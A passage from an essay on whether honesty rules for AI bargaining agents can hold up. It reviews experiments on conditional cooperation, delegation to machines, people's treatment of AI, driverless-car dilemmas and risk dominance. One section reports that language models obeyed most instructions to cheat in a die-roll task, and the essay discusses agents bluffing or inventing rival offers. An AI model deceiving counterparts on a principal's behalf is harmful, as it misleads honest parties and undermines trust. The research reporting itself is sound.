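Honesty in sales could decline in the same way. Suppose a laptop maker learns that its rivals' agents overstate battery life by 10%. It lets its own agent go to 12%, the rivals respond with 14%, and eventually buyers ignore the figures, although each firm only meant to roughly match its rivals. This could happen even if firms had good reason to believe that their competitors were mostly honest. A precise rule, such as one against stating any battery life that the firm has not measured, is much less open to this gradual decline than a general commitment to fair dealing.

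Groups in the laboratory can often stop contributions from declining. The survey *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments* (Chaudhuri, 2010) found that conditional cooperators often keep contributions high when they can pay to punish free riders. Expressing disapproval, passing on advice and grouping cooperative people together can also help.

### What restraint costs, and what exploitation does to the other side

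In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022) tested whether conditional cooperation is a character trait that shows up in any game. They had the same people play eight sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. Of the 138 online workers they recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk in 2019, 106 finished, as did 143 of the 152 students they recruited at the University of Nottingham in 2021. Before each game, participants answered eight questions to check that they had understood the payoffs. They learned nothing about their partner's choices until the end, when the computer picked one game to pay out.

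The payoff for mutual cooperation was 500 points in every game. The table gives the other payoffs and the percentage of people who, as second movers, copied the first mover. The fourth column gives (T − R)/(T − S), Fehr and Schmidt's threshold for the weight β.

| Exploiting a cooperator (T) | Both defect (P) | Being exploited (S) | Threshold | Online workers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
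| 600 | 200 | 20 | 0.17 | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| 600 | 400 | 40 | 0.18 | 48.1% | 48.3% |
| 600 | 200 | 90 | 0.20 | 35.8% | 37.8% |
| 600 | 400 | 180 | 0.24 | 44.3% | 36.4% |
| 800 | 200 | 20 | 0.38 | 38.7% | 32.9% |
| 800 | 400 | 40 | 0.39 | 34.9% | 38.5% |
| 800 | 200 | 90 | 0.42 | 33.0% | 28.0% |
| 800 | 400 | 180 | 0.48 | 27.4% | 32.2% |

The share of conditional cooperators ranged from 27% to 48% among the workers and from 28% to 48% among the students. Raising the payoff for exploitation from 600 to 800, with the other payoffs unchanged, lowered the share by 3 to 17 percentage points. Making exploitation more harmful to the first mover raised the share by 4 to 12 points. All 16 differences were in the expected direction, but only five of the eight for the higher payoff and one of the eight for the greater harm were individually statistically significant, so the evidence on harm is weaker.

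The bluffing example's payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) are closest to those in the row with 800, 200 and 20, where 39% of the workers and 33% of the students were conditional cooperators.

More than 70% of the workers and more than 70% of the students changed strategy at least once across the eight games. Only 13% of workers and 10% of students were conditional cooperators in all eight, while 13% of workers and 19% of students were free riders in all eight. In the published version of the paper, Baader and colleagues concluded that conditional cooperation is "not a fixed trait". So if a survey finds that 40% of managers are conditional cooperators in one kind of deal, a regulator can't infer from it how many there will be in a more tempting one.

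In Ao and Wu's model, the bonus b is fixed, so principals don't care how badly a bluff would hurt an honest counterpart. The people in these games apparently did care, as one would expect from Fehr and Schmidt's formula.

Selfish people who sometimes make mistakes could produce a similar pattern, because they would make more mistakes when each one costs them little. Baader and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in 2022, in which 97 Nottingham students made the second mover's choice in 64 games. Mutual cooperation was worth £10, and exploiting a cooperator was worth £8, £12, £16 or £20. When exploitation paid £2 less than cooperation, 97% cooperated, so mistakes were rare. If the students had cared only about money, very few should have cooperated when exploitation paid £2 more, but a substantial number did. When exploitation paid £20, twice as much as cooperation, 20% still cooperated.

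Twelve of the 97 always took whatever paid them most, and six always cooperated. For 70 of the others, the researchers could estimate how much weight each person gave to their partner's payoff. The average was 0.41, just above the 0.4 threshold in the bluffing example, and for 64 of the 70 the weight was clearly above zero. Most people, then, care about the harm they do, but they hold back only when they don't have to give up too much.

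This makes the choice between assurance and penalties less stark than it would be if types were fixed. In the bluffing example, an expected fine of 1 would lower the payoff for exploiting an honest firm from 5 to 4, and the threshold from 0.4 to 0.25. That fine is too small to deter an owner who cares only about money. But an owner with a weight of 0.3, who would bluff an honest counterpart without the fine, would be honest with it. A modest penalty can therefore turn some owners into conditional cooperators, who would still need assurance about the other side.

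### Firms and larger stakes

Experiments outside the laboratory also show that people respond to what others do. Students at the University of Zurich can add donations of 7 and 5 francs to their fees each semester. Gächter describes an experiment in which Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier told 1,000 of them that 64% of students had donated in the past, and another 1,000 that 46% had. Those who saw the higher figure were more likely to donate. In a similar experiment at a museum in New Zealand, visitors gave more when the transparent donation box already had money in it. These experiments involved small sums, and they measured the average response to information about others' giving, not how many people would decline to exploit others who were all cooperating.

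How much larger stakes matter depends on which account of people's preferences is right. If every payoff in the bluffing example were a hundred times larger, the threshold under Fehr and Schmidt's formula would still be 0.4, and the same owners would be honest with an honest counterpart. But if an owner values mutual honesty at a fixed $3,000, she would be honest when bluffing brings an extra $2,000 and not when it brings an extra $200,000. Results from Baader and colleagues' games fit a weight on the other side's loss better than a fixed bonus, but the most anyone could gain by exploiting a partner was £10, so the same weights may not apply to a contract worth millions.

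Even the step from imaginary money to small amounts of real money changes some people's choices. *Validating a survey measure of conditional cooperation* (Fallucchi, Marietta Leina and Quercia, 2026) reports an experiment at the University of Verona in which 259 students said in an online survey how they would play a sequential prisoner's dilemma. At least a week later, they played one in the laboratory, where they could earn €19 by exploiting a cooperative partner or €15 by cooperating too. Over 70% were of the same type both times, but some who were conditional cooperators in the survey became free riders when the money was real.

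Answers to the same survey's standard questions about altruism, reciprocity and personality predicted very little about who would cooperate conditionally. A study of managers should therefore describe a particular deal, with its payoffs, and ask them what they would do. General questions about how much they value fairness are unlikely to help much.

Firms also tend to make decisions in groups. In *Teams contribute more and punish less* (2016), teams of three played a repeated public goods game and made each decision by majority or unanimous vote. When players could not punish one another, the teams contributed more than individuals did. *The Individual-Team Discontinuity Effect on Institutional Choices* (Kamei and Tabero, 2022) likewise found that teams sustained cooperation better than individuals when institutions for punishing free riders were available.

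However, teams are not always more cooperative than individuals. In other experiments, groups that had to decide unanimously gave less than individuals, and pairs of people kept contributions high when they faced the same pair every round but quickly cut them when they faced a new pair each time. If firms behave like these pairs, two companies that trade every month may need little help to restrain their agents, but restraint would be harder in an online marketplace where an agent deals with a different stranger each time.

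The teams in these experiments were also spending money they would otherwise take home. A purchasing manager spends her employer's money, and her bonus may depend on the discounts she gets. She may care about an honest supplier as much as a student in Nottingham does and still let the agent bluff, because otherwise she would have to explain a higher price to her boss.

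## Does acting through an AI agent change how people treat others?

In nearly all the experiments described so far, people made their own moves and knew they were dealing with other people. Someone who sends an AI agent to bargain instructs it beforehand, perhaps in one vague sentence, and her counterpart deals with software. Either difference could change how many people hold back from exploiting others.

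### Deciding in advance

de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player offers the other a share of a prize. If the other refuses, neither gets anything. They also used a milder version in which a refusal costs the proposer nothing. In each game, 197 online workers had 20 tickets for a $30 lottery to divide. Averaged over both games, those who programmed an agent to make the offer gave away 7.22 tickets, while those who made it themselves gave away 6.39.

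People were also tougher on stingy counterparts when they acted through an agent. In a second experiment, where the proposer always offered 2 or 3 tickets out of 20, people who replied directly accepted 62% of the time, and those who programmed an agent accepted 39% of the time. When people bargained over a consignment of mobile phones with an opponent who conceded almost nothing, 44% of those who negotiated for themselves reached a deal, compared with 23% of those who had trained an agent. An agent that makes fairer offers and refuses to give in to a greedy opponent is roughly what a conditional cooperator would want.

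Deciding in advance may matter more than using an agent. In a third experiment, people who used no agent but stated in advance which offers they would accept took 46% of the unfair offers, compared with 45% for people who programmed an agent and 60% for people who answered on the spot. The Zurich students who stated a reply to every possible first move, or filled in a table of contributions, were also deciding in advance, so their choices may be a reasonable guide to how people would programme an agent. However, de Melo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which deciding in advance made no difference in a prisoner's dilemma.

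Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, studied groups of six with a shared target. Each player starts with 40 units and gives 0, 2 or 4 to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120, all six keep what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance they all lose everything.

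If the other five players give 20 units each, the sixth keeps 20 if she also gives 20, but only 4 on average if she gives nothing. If nobody else gives, she can't reach the target alone and should keep her money. The game therefore has the two equilibria of an assurance game, even for players who care only about money. However, a player can still profit from free riding if the others give more than their share.

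| Who played | Groups | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 12 | 66.7% |
| Agents that people chose from five types | 15 | 87% |
| Agents that people set up themselves | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that an agent commits its user to the plan she made at the start. If she decided round by round instead, she might see others give nothing, feel betrayed and stop giving.

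The samples are small, though. If two more human groups had succeeded, their rate would have been 83%. Commitment also can't explain everything. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* describes 2019 experiments in which people decided whether a self-driving car should run its air conditioning for their comfort or leave it off for the environment. They cooperated more when they programmed the car in advance. According to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, this was still true when they could change their minds at any time, so thinking ahead may be enough to increase cooperation.

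The agents people set up for the shared target were also unlike conditional cooperators. About 41% of the 48 participants told their agent to give when the others fell short, and only 10% told it to give when the others had given enough. Making up a shortfall makes sense when the group has to reach a fixed target, but a firm whose rivals bluff has no such target.

### Vague instructions

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested what happens when people can delegate to a machine without spelling out what it will do, as they must when they programme a rule. In their first study, 597 Americans watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. The true rolls added up to 35, so a participant could gain at most 25 cents by cheating. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and others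 left the reporting to a machine that they instructed in one of three ways.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Typed in the results themselves | 95% |
| Gave the machine a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Picked a set of example reports to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

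A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same percentages among those who did. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people find cheating morally uncomfortable, but less so when they don't have to tell the machine how to cheat. The 15% may be a little too low, because the researchers counted every dial setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. Even so, a purchasing manager who would never type "invent a cheaper offer from another supplier" might happily type "get the lowest price you can", and an unrestrained agent could bluff in response to either.

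When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating. They asked for no more cheating from machines than from human delegates. In a similar experiment on tax evasion, declared income differed by only two percentage points between machine and human delegates.

Human and AI delegates differed much more. People obeyed roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they lost money by refusing. Language models obeyed roughly 60% to 95%. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 and 2024, so current agents may behave differently. With three of the four, general reminders about honesty did little in the die-roll task. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed after the user's instructions, worked best.

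A human buyer sometimes refuses to lie to a supplier, even when her boss wants her to. A firm that replaces her with an unrestrained AI agent may therefore lose a check on its own conduct.

In another of the experiments, people chose a delegate after seeing its past reports instead of writing instructions. They preferred dishonest delegates, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. A market for agents would offer principals a similar choice, so this result seems to count against the hopeful view. But only the experimenter loses money in the die-roll task, and only the Red Cross does in the tax task. Neither task includes a rival who might also cheat or a counterpart who might be honest in return, so someone who takes 25 cents from a researcher might still refuse to deceive an honest supplier.

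### Delegates that face other players

Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis have since tested delegation in games with another player. *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026), from the German research centre RC Trust, describes the first results of a programme designed for 3,200 participants. Participants play for themselves, have to delegate, or choose whether to delegate. Those who delegate write rules, set goals, select training data or prompt a language model.

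Delegation made people more generous in the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. But it reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game (in which a player does best to cooperate only if the other doesn't). The stag hunt result matters most here because the stag hunt is an assurance game, where greed is an unlikely reason to defect. People who delegated may have been less sure what their partners would do, in which case assurance could help.

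The participants were also more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money than playing the game themselves. A user could therefore stop using a restrained agent that passes up a few good deals, even if she approved of its rules when she first tried it.

*Choose Your Agent* reports a more favourable result. Its 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three, and a language model could take over a player's turns. When it did, players without its help gained 21.6% more, because the model proposed better trades than people did. Players could only propose, accept or decline trades, so the model had little opportunity to deceive anyone. An agent that is good at finding trades can benefit the other players whether or not it would lie to them.

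### How people treat someone else's agent

People who deal with an AI agent may behave differently too. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that Pactum's AI agents already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart. A supplier who would be honest with Walmart's human buyer might not be honest with the agent.

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) compared how people treat humans and AI in several games. In the trust game, the first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or pass the decision to the second. The second player can then cooperate, which gives each player 70, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Each point was worth two cents. The AI's choices imitated those of human players.

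In this game, 83% of second players thought an AI would cooperate, and 79% thought a human would. But when the first player had cooperated, 75% of second players cooperated with a human and only 34% with an AI. These second players had as much assurance as the pump maker's owner with an exemption, yet most still didn't cooperate with an AI.

In the prisoner's dilemma, 49% cooperated with humans and 36% with AI. In the stag hunt, where exploiting a cooperative partner doesn't pay, the rates were 86% and 80%, too close to count as a real difference. People treated the AI worse mainly when they could gain from doing so, so they were not simply trying to beat it. They also felt guilty about exploiting humans but not about exploiting AI. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, that would mean a smaller β towards machines.

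This could directly reduce a principal's earnings. At the rates in the trust game, a human who moves first and cooperates earns about 53 points on average, compared with 30 if she stops. An AI that moves first and cooperates earns about 24, so its principal would earn more if it stopped.

People sometimes treat an AI agent worse than a person even when the agent represents someone who stands to gain. In de Melo and colleagues' first experiment, people offered 7.27 tickets to another participant but only 6.34 to an agent acting for a participant. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) found no difference in cooperation when people played a prisoner's dilemma once. When they played repeatedly, they cooperated less with an artificial agent and were more likely to exploit it when they expected it to cooperate, even though it acted for a human.

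Other experiments find little or no penalty. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), participants' cooperation depended on how their group behaved, not on whether they thought a partner was human or AI. Only about 10% to 20% defected while expecting their partner to cooperate. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation. A principal can't assume that people will treat her agent worse, but she has reason to prepare for it, especially in a one-off deal where the other side can take the money and leave.

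She might prepare by choosing an agent that is honest but firm. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that people cooperated with language models as much as with humans when the models acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically. A restrained agent can't invent a rival offer, but it can ask for proof, insist on payment before delivery, and walk away from a bad deal. De Melo and colleagues also suggest reminding counterparts of the person an agent works for.

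In de Melo and colleagues' first experiment, programming an agent raised offers by 0.83 tickets, and facing one lowered them by 0.93. If both sides use agents, these effects may cancel out, and an offer from one agent to another would be about as fair as an offer from one person to another. A principal who uses an agent while her counterpart acts in person loses out, because she makes fairer offers and receives less fair ones.

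None of these experiments varies whether other people's agents are bound. The closest is a self-driving car experiment in which programming the car in advance increased cooperation whether the others behaved cooperatively or competitively, but those others were free to do as they liked. Nobody has shown whether the people who turned the dial towards profit would have turned it towards accuracy if they had known that every rival's dial was locked there.

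Terrucha and Köbis could test this in their prisoner's dilemma by randomly choosing half of the people who delegate and truthfully telling them that software stops their partner's delegate from defecting.

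## Would people buy self-sacrificing cars if everyone had to?

The best-known evidence on whether people would accept a law restraining everyone's machines concerns driverless cars. Suppose ten pedestrians step into the road and a car can't brake in time. It can run them over, or swerve into a barrier and kill its only passenger. A self-sacrificing car does whichever kills fewer people, while a protective car saves its passengers however many other people die. The self-sacrificing car is an extreme case of restraint, because it lets its owner die when saving them would kill more people.

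Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, found that Americans thought self-sacrificing cars were more moral and were happy for other people to have them, but were reluctant to buy one. They also opposed a law requiring such cars, whereas someone who held the hopeful view of AI agents would have expected them to support it.

### Six surveys from 2015

Bonnefon and colleagues recruited people online between June and November 2015 and paid them 25 cents each. According to *Driving on autopilot*, Science in the Classroom's annotated version of the paper, 1,928 people took part in the six surveys.

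In one survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians it would save.

A separate group of 259 people rated from 1 to 100 how likely they would be to buy each kind of car. When they imagined a family member riding with them, the median was 19 for the self-sacrificing car and 50 for the protective one, though on average they still rated the sacrifice as moral. But *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the self-sacrificing car, and that most cars carry only one person.

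Another 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. Programming it to kill its passenger to save ten pedestrians got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a choice for other people's cars, but only 33 as a choice for their own.

Bonnefon and colleagues then asked 376 people about legally enforcing the sacrifice. The median rating for its morality was 70 out of 100, but average support for enforcing it stayed below 50 in every version of the question. Support was highest when a driverless car could save ten people, with a 95% interval for the average of 33 to 46. They also asked 393 people how likely they would be to buy a driverless car with and without such a law. The median was 59 without the law and 21 with it.

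### What the drop from 59 to 21 means

People were far less willing to buy a driverless car if a law required every such car to be self-sacrificing. If they had turned down self-sacrificing cars only because everyone else's car would be protective, the law should have removed their objection and left them at least as willing to buy. People also weren't especially pessimistic about other cars to begin with. In the survey of 182 people, 67% expected that driverless cars would actually minimise deaths.

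That is a problem for a simple assurance reading, but the question about the law changed two things at once. Under the law, other people's cars would spare the buyer when she was on foot, but her own car might kill her. The low figure could mean that she didn't value the first change at all, or that she valued it less than she disliked the second. To find out, researchers would have to ask about the same self-sacrificing car twice, once with a guarantee that all other cars are self-sacrificing and once without.

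The nearest substitute is to compare two of the surveys. The median likelihood of buying a self-sacrificing car was 19 with no law and 21 with one, which suggests that the guarantee made people only slightly more willing to buy. The comparison is rough, because different people answered the two surveys and the 19 applies only to those who imagined a relative in the car.

People could also refuse to buy any driverless car. Someone who keeps driving herself is safer around other people's self-sacrificing cars and never has to ride in one, so she is in much the same position as the exempt owner in the exemption test. A low likelihood of buying could therefore reflect either free riding or fear of a car that might sacrifice its owner.

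Bonnefon and colleagues worried that opting out in this way would lead to more deaths than the law prevented. They cited an estimate that driverless cars could eliminate up to 90% of accidents. Suppose that 100 people a year would die on a town's roads if everyone drove themselves. If half the traffic is driverless, and driverless cars cause a tenth as many deaths, 55 people die, 50 in accidents caused by human drivers and five in accidents caused by driverless cars. If the law cuts the driverless share to a fifth, 82 people die. The law then leads to 27 more deaths, when it could have prevented at most the five caused by driverless cars.

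Feess and Muehlheusser (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, reached a similar conclusion with a game-theoretic model. People are more willing to adopt a car that puts them first, so a regulator who wants driverless cars on the road has to let the cars give passengers a rather high level of protection.

The size of the stake matters as well. In Baader and colleagues' games, differences of a few pounds changed how many people cooperated. Here the respondent's own life was at stake, and in the family question a relative's life was too. A person who won't die for ten strangers may still be willing to give up a dishonest discount.

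### A mandatory ethics setting

Gogoll and Müller argued in 2017 that a law of this kind would be in people's own interest, even if they thought they would never use such a car. They compared a personal ethics setting, where each owner decides whom the car should protect, to a mandatory ethics setting that is the same for everyone and minimises deaths. They thought personal settings would most likely lead to a prisoner's dilemma.

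Imagine a town of a million people who all own driverless cars and all ride and walk equally often. Ten times a year, a car can save either its one passenger or ten pedestrians, but not both. The table shows one resident's yearly risk of dying in such a crash, in chances per million.

| | Everyone else's car is self-sacrificing | Everyone else's car is protective |
|---|---|---|
| **Her car is self-sacrificing** | 10 | 110 |
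| **Her car is protective** | 0 | 100 |

A protective car lowers its buyer's risk by 10 whatever others choose. If everyone buys one for this reason, each person's risk is 100, whereas a rule requiring everyone to buy self-sacrificing cars would have lowered it to 10.

She also loses the same 10 from her own restraint in either column. A guarantee about other people's cars makes her much safer as a pedestrian, but it doesn't reduce that loss. The guarantee would change her choice only if she cared about doing her part when others did theirs, which the bonus b represents in the bluffing example.

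The table makes the opposition to the law harder to explain. The law cuts every resident's risk by 90%, so even purely selfish residents should vote for it, as with the hockey helmets. Most people in the 2015 surveys did not want the law, so they either were not thinking about this game or did not accept its assumptions. Perhaps they disliked the idea of a government ordering a car to kill its passenger, or expected to keep driving manually.

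Gogoll and Müller doubted that carmakers could agree on such a setting without a law. Manufacturers are spread around the world, and a common standard would be especially hard to reach if it went against what their customers wanted.

*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both of their options and argues, from moral duties as well as consequences, that cars should have no ethics settings. Lawmakers have also been cautious. In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) describes the treatment of these dilemmas in Germany's 2021 Autonomous Driving Act as "(non-)regulation".

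If a country adopted a mandatory setting, opposition might soften. *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine* describes an earlier experiment by Bert Huang, the paper's author, in which knowing the law could influence whether people thought it right to sacrifice one person to save others from a runaway train.

### Passengers who are also pedestrians

One explanation for the opposition is that people forgot they would sometimes be on foot. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, a commentary on the surveys, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017) objected that people who had to imagine themselves as passengers saw only one side of the situation. A car that protects its passengers is attractive to someone riding in it, but its buyer will also have to cross roads in front of other people's protective cars.

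In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Martin, Kusev and van Schaik gave 300 people an imaginary £50,000 each to divide between a self-sacrificing car and a protective one. People who read that they were the passenger put about £10,000 less on the self-sacrificing car than on the protective one. Those who read that they could be either the passenger or one of ten pedestrians put about £30,000 more on the self-sacrificing car than on the protective one. A second experiment with another 300 people found differences in the same directions, of about £6,000 and £28,000 respectively.

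Martin and colleagues concluded that seeing both sides removes the conflict between what people approve of and what they buy. But the scenario may remove the temptation. A real buyer is nearly always inside her own car when it has to choose, and the cars that threaten her on foot belong to other people. When she reads that she might be a pedestrian in front of the car she is buying, she is in effect choosing one setting for all cars. In the town of a million people, she is then choosing between risks of 10 and 100, without the tempting option of 0.

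The experiments are better evidence of what rule people would vote for than of what they would buy, and the evidence on voting is encouraging. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) similarly found that people were more likely to favour saving the greater number in a policy decision about driverless cars if they had first thought about a dilemma as if they didn't know which of those affected they would be. Part of the opposition in 2015 may therefore have come from asking people to imagine themselves as the passenger.

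### Later surveys

Gill (2021), in *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, asked 1,006 Americans whether a car should protect its passengers first, protect pedestrians first, or give neither priority. A significantly larger share put passengers first for a car they would use themselves than for driverless cars in general, the same gap Bonnefon and colleagues had found.

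Gill also tried to close this gap. Some participants read that most respondents in earlier research had chosen to protect pedestrians or to give no priority. Others saw "no priority" as the default setting. Still others were told that everyone would be able to see their choice, an idea from *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2017). None of this made a significant difference.

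The message about what most people chose is perhaps the closest anyone has come to testing assurance with cars, and its failure is a second piece of evidence against the hopeful view. But the assurance was weak, because hearing what strangers picked in a questionnaire is very different from knowing that every car on the road will swerve for you.

The quarter of Gill's sample most interested in buying a driverless car were also more likely than the rest to put passengers first. They wanted everyone else's cars to do the same, so their principles didn't conflict with what they would buy. These people didn't need assurance, and they would probably be the first customers.

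Other studies found more willingness to make sacrifices. In four experiments in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021), most people programmed their own car to save five pedestrians instead of the driver, although the choice depended on the risk to the driver. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018) also found a "surprisingly high willingness" among people to sacrifice themselves. People who make this choice in an experiment might still not buy such a car or put their child in it.

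The largest body of cross-country evidence comes from the Moral Machine experiment, in which millions of people from over 200 countries and territories judged which outcome of a driverless car crash was more acceptable. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports that a preference for saving more lives was among the strongest and held across cultural groups. That supports the claim that people around the world approve of cars that minimise deaths, but the evidence has the same limitation, because participants were not deciding whether to buy one.

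Some critics think this research is a distraction. As Gill summarises them, they object that these dilemmas are contrived and extremely rare, that a car could hardly detect one, and that real outcomes are never certain. Yet when Gill asked respondents to divide 100 points among ten challenges facing driverless cars, they gave the most to the choice between passenger and pedestrian (13.8, against 12.1 for bad weather). If the critics are right that such crashes are so rare, many people would turn down a much safer car because of something that will almost certainly never happen to them.

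In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) asked people about small risks of death instead of certain death. They showed 1,807 Germans a driverless car travelling between two other vehicles and let them move it sideways. The middle position made an accident least likely, and moving towards either vehicle raised the chance of hitting it. Any collision would kill everyone involved.

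On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, even when they imagined themselves inside the driverless car and doing so raised their own risk of dying. Passengers and outside observers chose much the same positions. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the social dilemma may lessen when the question is about risk. However, they asked where the car should drive, not which car people would buy. In 2015, people who imagined themselves as passengers also approved of the sacrifice, and the conflict appeared only when they thought about buying.

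Bonnefon and colleagues warned that their figures described opinion on a very new public issue and might not last. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, but nobody appears to have repeated the 2015 questions about the law, so it isn't clear whether attitudes have changed. Recent research has mostly turned to other questions. NC State (2025) announced a study of moral judgements in low-stakes traffic situations. *All things equal*, published the same year, reports interviews with experts on driverless vehicles. One expert wanted a high bar for sacrificing one life to save a few, and pointed out that pedestrians, unlike the cars' users, had not taken on the risk.

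The popularity of driverless taxis wouldn't settle the question either. A passenger who takes one every day trusts its ordinary driving, but she hasn't chosen how it would behave in a fatal dilemma and probably doesn't know. When Gill asked people about a car they would rent, they were about as protective of themselves as when they imagined buying one.

### From cars to agents

A company that sells restrained AI agents should expect the same gap between approval and sales. If 80% of people say that agents ought to be honest, that is weak evidence that 80% would pay for an honest one. Users can also opt out of agents by doing their own bargaining, as car buyers can opt out of self-driving cars. If early users of agents resemble Gill's likely early adopters, they may care less about restraint than the public does.

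Much of what made the car surveys so discouraging was the risk of death, which users of restrained AI agents don't face. If an agent's honesty costs its user a $100 discount, a marketplace that wanted honest agents could refund the $100, whereas a carmaker could not compensate a passenger who had died.

Bargaining agents also deal with counterparts who face the same choice. In the bluffing example, two honest firms each gain 3 instead of 1 from the same deals in which they refrain from bluffing. A passenger whose car swerves gets nothing in return from the ten pedestrians, and her own safety on foot depends on what other owners have chosen. People who like to return good treatment therefore have more reason to be honest with a supplier than to buy a self-sacrificing car. People who use bargaining agents are also less likely to forget the other side's position, since the same person may sell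 a sofa through an agent one month and buy a laptop from someone else's agent the next.

In one respect, though, restraint may be harder to maintain in agents than in cars. Most owners of a self-sacrificing car would never experience the downside of its programming, because the dilemma would never arise. A purchasing manager with a restrained agent could see every quarter how much more she pays than a rival whose agent bluffs.

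## How much assurance is enough, and when does restraint unravel?

A purchasing manager who sees her rivals gain by bluffing may still keep her own agent honest if she expects most of the firms it deals with to be honest. How many she must expect to be honest depends on the payoffs, and the bluffing example gives an exact figure.

Let p be the probability that the pump maker's owner puts on the motor maker being honest. If her own agent is honest, she gets R + b from an honest counterpart and S from a bluffer, or p(R + b) + (1 − p)S on average. If her agent bluffs, she averages pT + (1 − p)P. Honesty is at least as good when

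p(R + b − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S)

The left side is what honesty gains her with an honest firm, and the right side is what it costs her with a bluffer, each weighted by its probability. Solving for p gives her belief threshold, the lowest p at which she should be honest:

p = (P − S) / (R + b − T + P − S)

With the payoffs in the example (5, 3, 1 and 0), this simplifies to 1/(b − 1). An owner with b = 2 has to be certain of the motor maker. The minimum confidence she needs falls to two-thirds at b = 2.5, one half at b = 3 and one quarter at b = 5.

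Fines and compensation could also lower the confidence an owner needs to stay honest. An expected fine of 0.5 for bluffing lowers both T and P by 0.5, so the threshold for an owner with b = 3 drops from 50% to 25%. If a marketplace instead pays 0.5 to any honest firm that a bluffer exploits, S rises from 0 to 0.5 and her threshold drops to 33%.

### Why the safer outcome can win

Suppose both owners have b = 2.5. Mutual honesty is worth 5.5 to each and mutual bluffing only 1. But an owner who has no idea what the other will do, and so assumes even odds, averages 2.75 by being honest and 3 by bluffing. This makes mutual bluffing what the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called risk dominant. In a two-player game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the better reply to a 50–50 guess. Mutual honesty is risk dominant when the belief threshold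 is below one half, which here means b above 3.

Harsanyi and Selten still expected rational players to choose the equilibrium that is better for everyone, and used risk dominance only when that principle didn't single out one equilibrium. Later theorists found reasons to expect the safer equilibrium instead.

One reason, from Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, is that people don't see the payoffs perfectly. Suppose honest dealing is worth the same b to both owners, but each has only her own slightly inaccurate estimate of it. An owner who estimates 2.01 needs to be 99% sure that the other will be honest. But there is about an even chance that the other's estimate is lower than hers, and if it is below 2, the other will certainly bluff. She can't be 99% sure, so she bluffs. An owner who estimates 2.02 can predict this and faces similar odds, so she bluffs too. The same reasoning applies to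 each slightly higher estimate up to 3, where an even chance that the other will be honest is enough. Two owners whose true b is 2.5 would therefore both bluff, although each is sure that both would gain from honesty.

Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, gave a different reason in 1993. In their models people mostly respond to what others have recently done, but occasionally someone makes a mistake or tries something new. In a market of ten firms whose owners all have b = 2.5, each firm is honest if at least two thirds of the ten were honest last time. Four lapses at once are enough to turn everybody from honesty to bluffing, but seven firms have to turn honest at once to reverse it. If each firm has a 5% chance of departing from its usual behaviour in any round, four or more do so about once in a thousand rounds, and seven or more about once in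 12 million. Honesty can therefore last a long time in such a market, but once lost it is very unlikely to return by accident.

### Stag hunts in the laboratory

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) measured how much people's choices depend on how confident they need to be that their partner will cooperate. In the experiment, 70 students at Brown University played 16 stag hunts at once, for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. Two players who both chose the stag got 90 points each, and two who both chose the hare got 60 each. The other payoffs varied from game to game, and one game, picked at random, paid 35 cents a point. The table shows four of the games, each with the value of b that would give an owner in the bluffing example the same threshold.

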